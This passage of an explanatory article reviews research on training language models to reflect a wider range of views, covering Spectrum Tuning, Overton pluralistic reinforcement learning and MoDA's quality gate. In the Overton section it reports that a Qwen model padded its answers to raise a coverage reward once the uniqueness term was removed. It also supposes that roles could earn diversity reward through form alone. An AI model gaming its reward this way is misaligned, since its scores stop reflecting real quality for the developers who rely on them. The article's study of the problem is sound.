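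Spectrum Tuning also gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.015 for the base model, 0.223 for the tuned version and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. On another opinion dataset, Gemma's calibration was worse after Spectrum Tuning (0.116) than before it (0.069).

To see how variety trades off against correctness, the researchers gave the models 22 tasks that have many valid answers and an automatic check. They sampled 100 answers to each task and counted the different valid ones. Averaged over the three models, the counts were:

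| What the prompt contained | Base | Developer's tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models needed examples to produce valid answers, while the tuned models gave valid but repetitive answers. Spectrum Tuning helped most when the prompt had no examples, which is how most people use a model.

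### Whether the data or the method matters

Another experiment by Sorensen and colleagues bears on why SFT narrows a model. They kept the training step the same but used data from tasks with a single correct answer. The average divergence from the target distributions rose from 0.083 for the base models to 0.111. With the same amount of Spectrum data, it was 0.086, and with the full Spectrum dataset it was 0.069. The same kind of SFT therefore moved models towards or away from people's answers depending on the examples.

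In the other, they started from the developers' tuned models instead of base models. The extra training reduced these models' average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models that started from base. Ordinary tuning evidently hadn't done lasting damage to the models' ability to match distributions. This doesn't show that a retrained chatbot would still converse well, because the extra training has nothing to do with conversation.

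That is also the method's main drawback. On standard tests with one correct answer, Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as their base models and generally worse than the developers' tuned versions. They also take a description and an input instead of a chat message, so the researchers had to use a prompt to get them to respond conversationally. Human raters judged whether Gemma's responses to 200 open-ended requests were valid. On a set of very open requests, the Spectrum version gave valid responses more often than the base model, and its responses were much more varied than the tuned model's. On the other set, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored instructions such as "In five words". The researchers suggest that giving the best single answer and covering the whole range may conflict so deeply that developers will need a different model for each.

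### Covering more views in one response

A model that matches public opinion still gives each user one view per response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes training a model to present the range of reasonable views in every response.

The training data come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with the values, rights and duties relevant to each. The researchers removed redundant perspectives and had a language model write more where fewer than five remained. This left 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each. The researchers call these perspectives human references, but a language model wrote the originals and people reviewed them.

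Training starts from small models that their developers had already tuned. SFT on 16,000 examples teaches the format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. GRPO then trains the model on a reward with three parts:

- *Coverage* is worth up to 1.5 points. A small model that compares the meanings of sentences matches the listed perspectives with the reference ones, and the reward depends on the share of reference perspectives that have a match. Each one can be matched only once.
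- *Uniqueness* is worth up to 0.3 points. It depends on how many of the listed perspectives remain after near-duplicates are merged.
- *Format* is worth up to 0.2 points.

Suppose a situation has five reference perspectives and a response lists four, two of which are equivalent. If the response matches three of the five references, coverage is 60%, which earns 1.2 points. Three of the four listed perspectives are distinct, so uniqueness is 75%, which earns 0.1 points.

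When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. A longer list has more chances to match a reference, so the model could pursue coverage by padding its answers. The padding didn't raise its score on situations with five perspectives, which was 53.9 without the uniqueness reward and 54.6 with it. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the score fell to 43.7, since a model can easily avoid repetition by listing fewer views.

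The main score comes from a classifier that estimates how likely a response is to imply each reference perspective, from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran the adjusted version of OP-Bench, the benchmark built on people's own opinions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. In this table, "prompted" models had explicit instructions to give several perspectives, while the trained models did not:

| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OP-Bench, prompted | OP-Bench, trained |
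|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training helped on both tests, but much less on OP-Bench. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 72% on the researchers' own test and by 10% on OP-Bench. Much of the gain on their own test probably came from the model learning to reproduce the style and categories of ValuePrism. On OP-Bench, a good prompt and a much larger model still did slightly better than any of the trained models.

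Measured quality improved with training. GPT-5.4 rated the responses for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the average for Qwen3 8B rose from 4.37 with prompting to 4.73 after training. The trained models also wrote shorter responses than the prompted ones. The ratings may partly reflect a preference for well-organised overviews, and they provide little evidence of how the model handles requests that don't call for a list of perspectives.

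### Six roles and a quality gate

*Mode-conditioned* reinforcement learning aims to make a model's responses differ from one another. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, in which the developer adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the model's instructions, giving the role a number but no personality. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six roles, and GRPO rewards each response for being both good and different from the other five.

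A response's diversity score is half the cosine distance between its embedding and that of the most similar other response. If five roles give the same answer and one gives a different answer, only the different answer receives a diversity reward.

Rewarding difference alone can encourage nonsense, so the researchers added a *quality gate*, a minimum score for receiving the diversity reward. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is the lowest score plus a set fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is a half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A new response that scores 4 can then receive the diversity reward, even though it is below the original model's average of 5, but one that scores 3 cannot. A separate quality reward encourages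 higher scores, and penalties discourage excessive length and switching between languages.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 prompts and compared several versions of the reward. Diversity in this table is the average cosine distance between responses to held-out open-ended questions, and accuracy is the average on seven standard tests when the model has a role in its instructions:

| Version | Diversity | Accuracy |
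|---|---|---|
| No training, roles in the prompt | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, low weight on diversity | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, ten times the weight | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Quality gate, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Quality gate, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

Without the gate, giving diversity more weight destroyed the model's accuracy. Training with a single role gave nearly as much variety as training with six, so the numbered roles mattered less than the method's name suggests. They do let the developer choose when the model gives varied answers. Without them, the model answers normally, and its accuracy in that mode rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

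With twice as much training, diversity reached 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, although one, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, fit the request less well.

The results are less reassuring when the model writes out its reasoning first. Diversity then reached 0.909, meaning responses to the same question had an average similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to *different* questions. The two studies may use different embedding models, but a figure this low suggests that some responses were off topic. On a creative-writing benchmark, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. Average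 accuracy over all seven tests still rose by a point.

*Forty Shades of Blue* covers creative writing, scientific ideas and open-ended chat, but not contested opinions. Its reward might not work for opinions, because embeddings can miss which side a text takes. Six roles could earn a high reward by changing the form of an answer without changing the opinion it expresses.

### Whether one gain brings another

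| Method | One response gives | Repeated responses give | Test on contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | One stance and an argument for it | Roughly one country's survey percentages | Survey questions, possibly reworded from training |
| Spectrum Tuning | One answer | Roughly people's percentages | GlobalOpinionQA, kept out of training |
| Overton reinforcement learning | A list of views and a summary | Not measured | 60 OP-Bench questions, with a model as judge |
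| MoDA | One answer | Different answers, with no population as the target | None |

Each method widens the kind of variety its training target measures, and there is little reason to expect other kinds to widen too. The Overton reward is highest when every response contains every reference view, so a model that learned it perfectly would give much the same list each time. That model would be useless for simulating a survey, and it would give a view held by 2% of people the same weight as one held by 60%. By contrast, a Spectrum-tuned or GDPO-trained model gives only one view per response, and MoDA's six answers may all express the majority view.

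Some of these goals could be combined. A GDPO-trained model already has a probability for each stance, so a chatbot could show one response per stance with its percentage, giving the user the whole range in a single reply, though nobody has tested this.

Spectrum Tuning has the best evidence on unseen survey questions, and Overton reinforcement learning has the best on unseen questions that need a written answer. OvertonBench's participants said whether answers represented their own views, but neither method was tested this way. The human raters in the Spectrum study judged only whether a response was valid. All four studies used research models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none tested its method in an assistant that people were using for their own questions.
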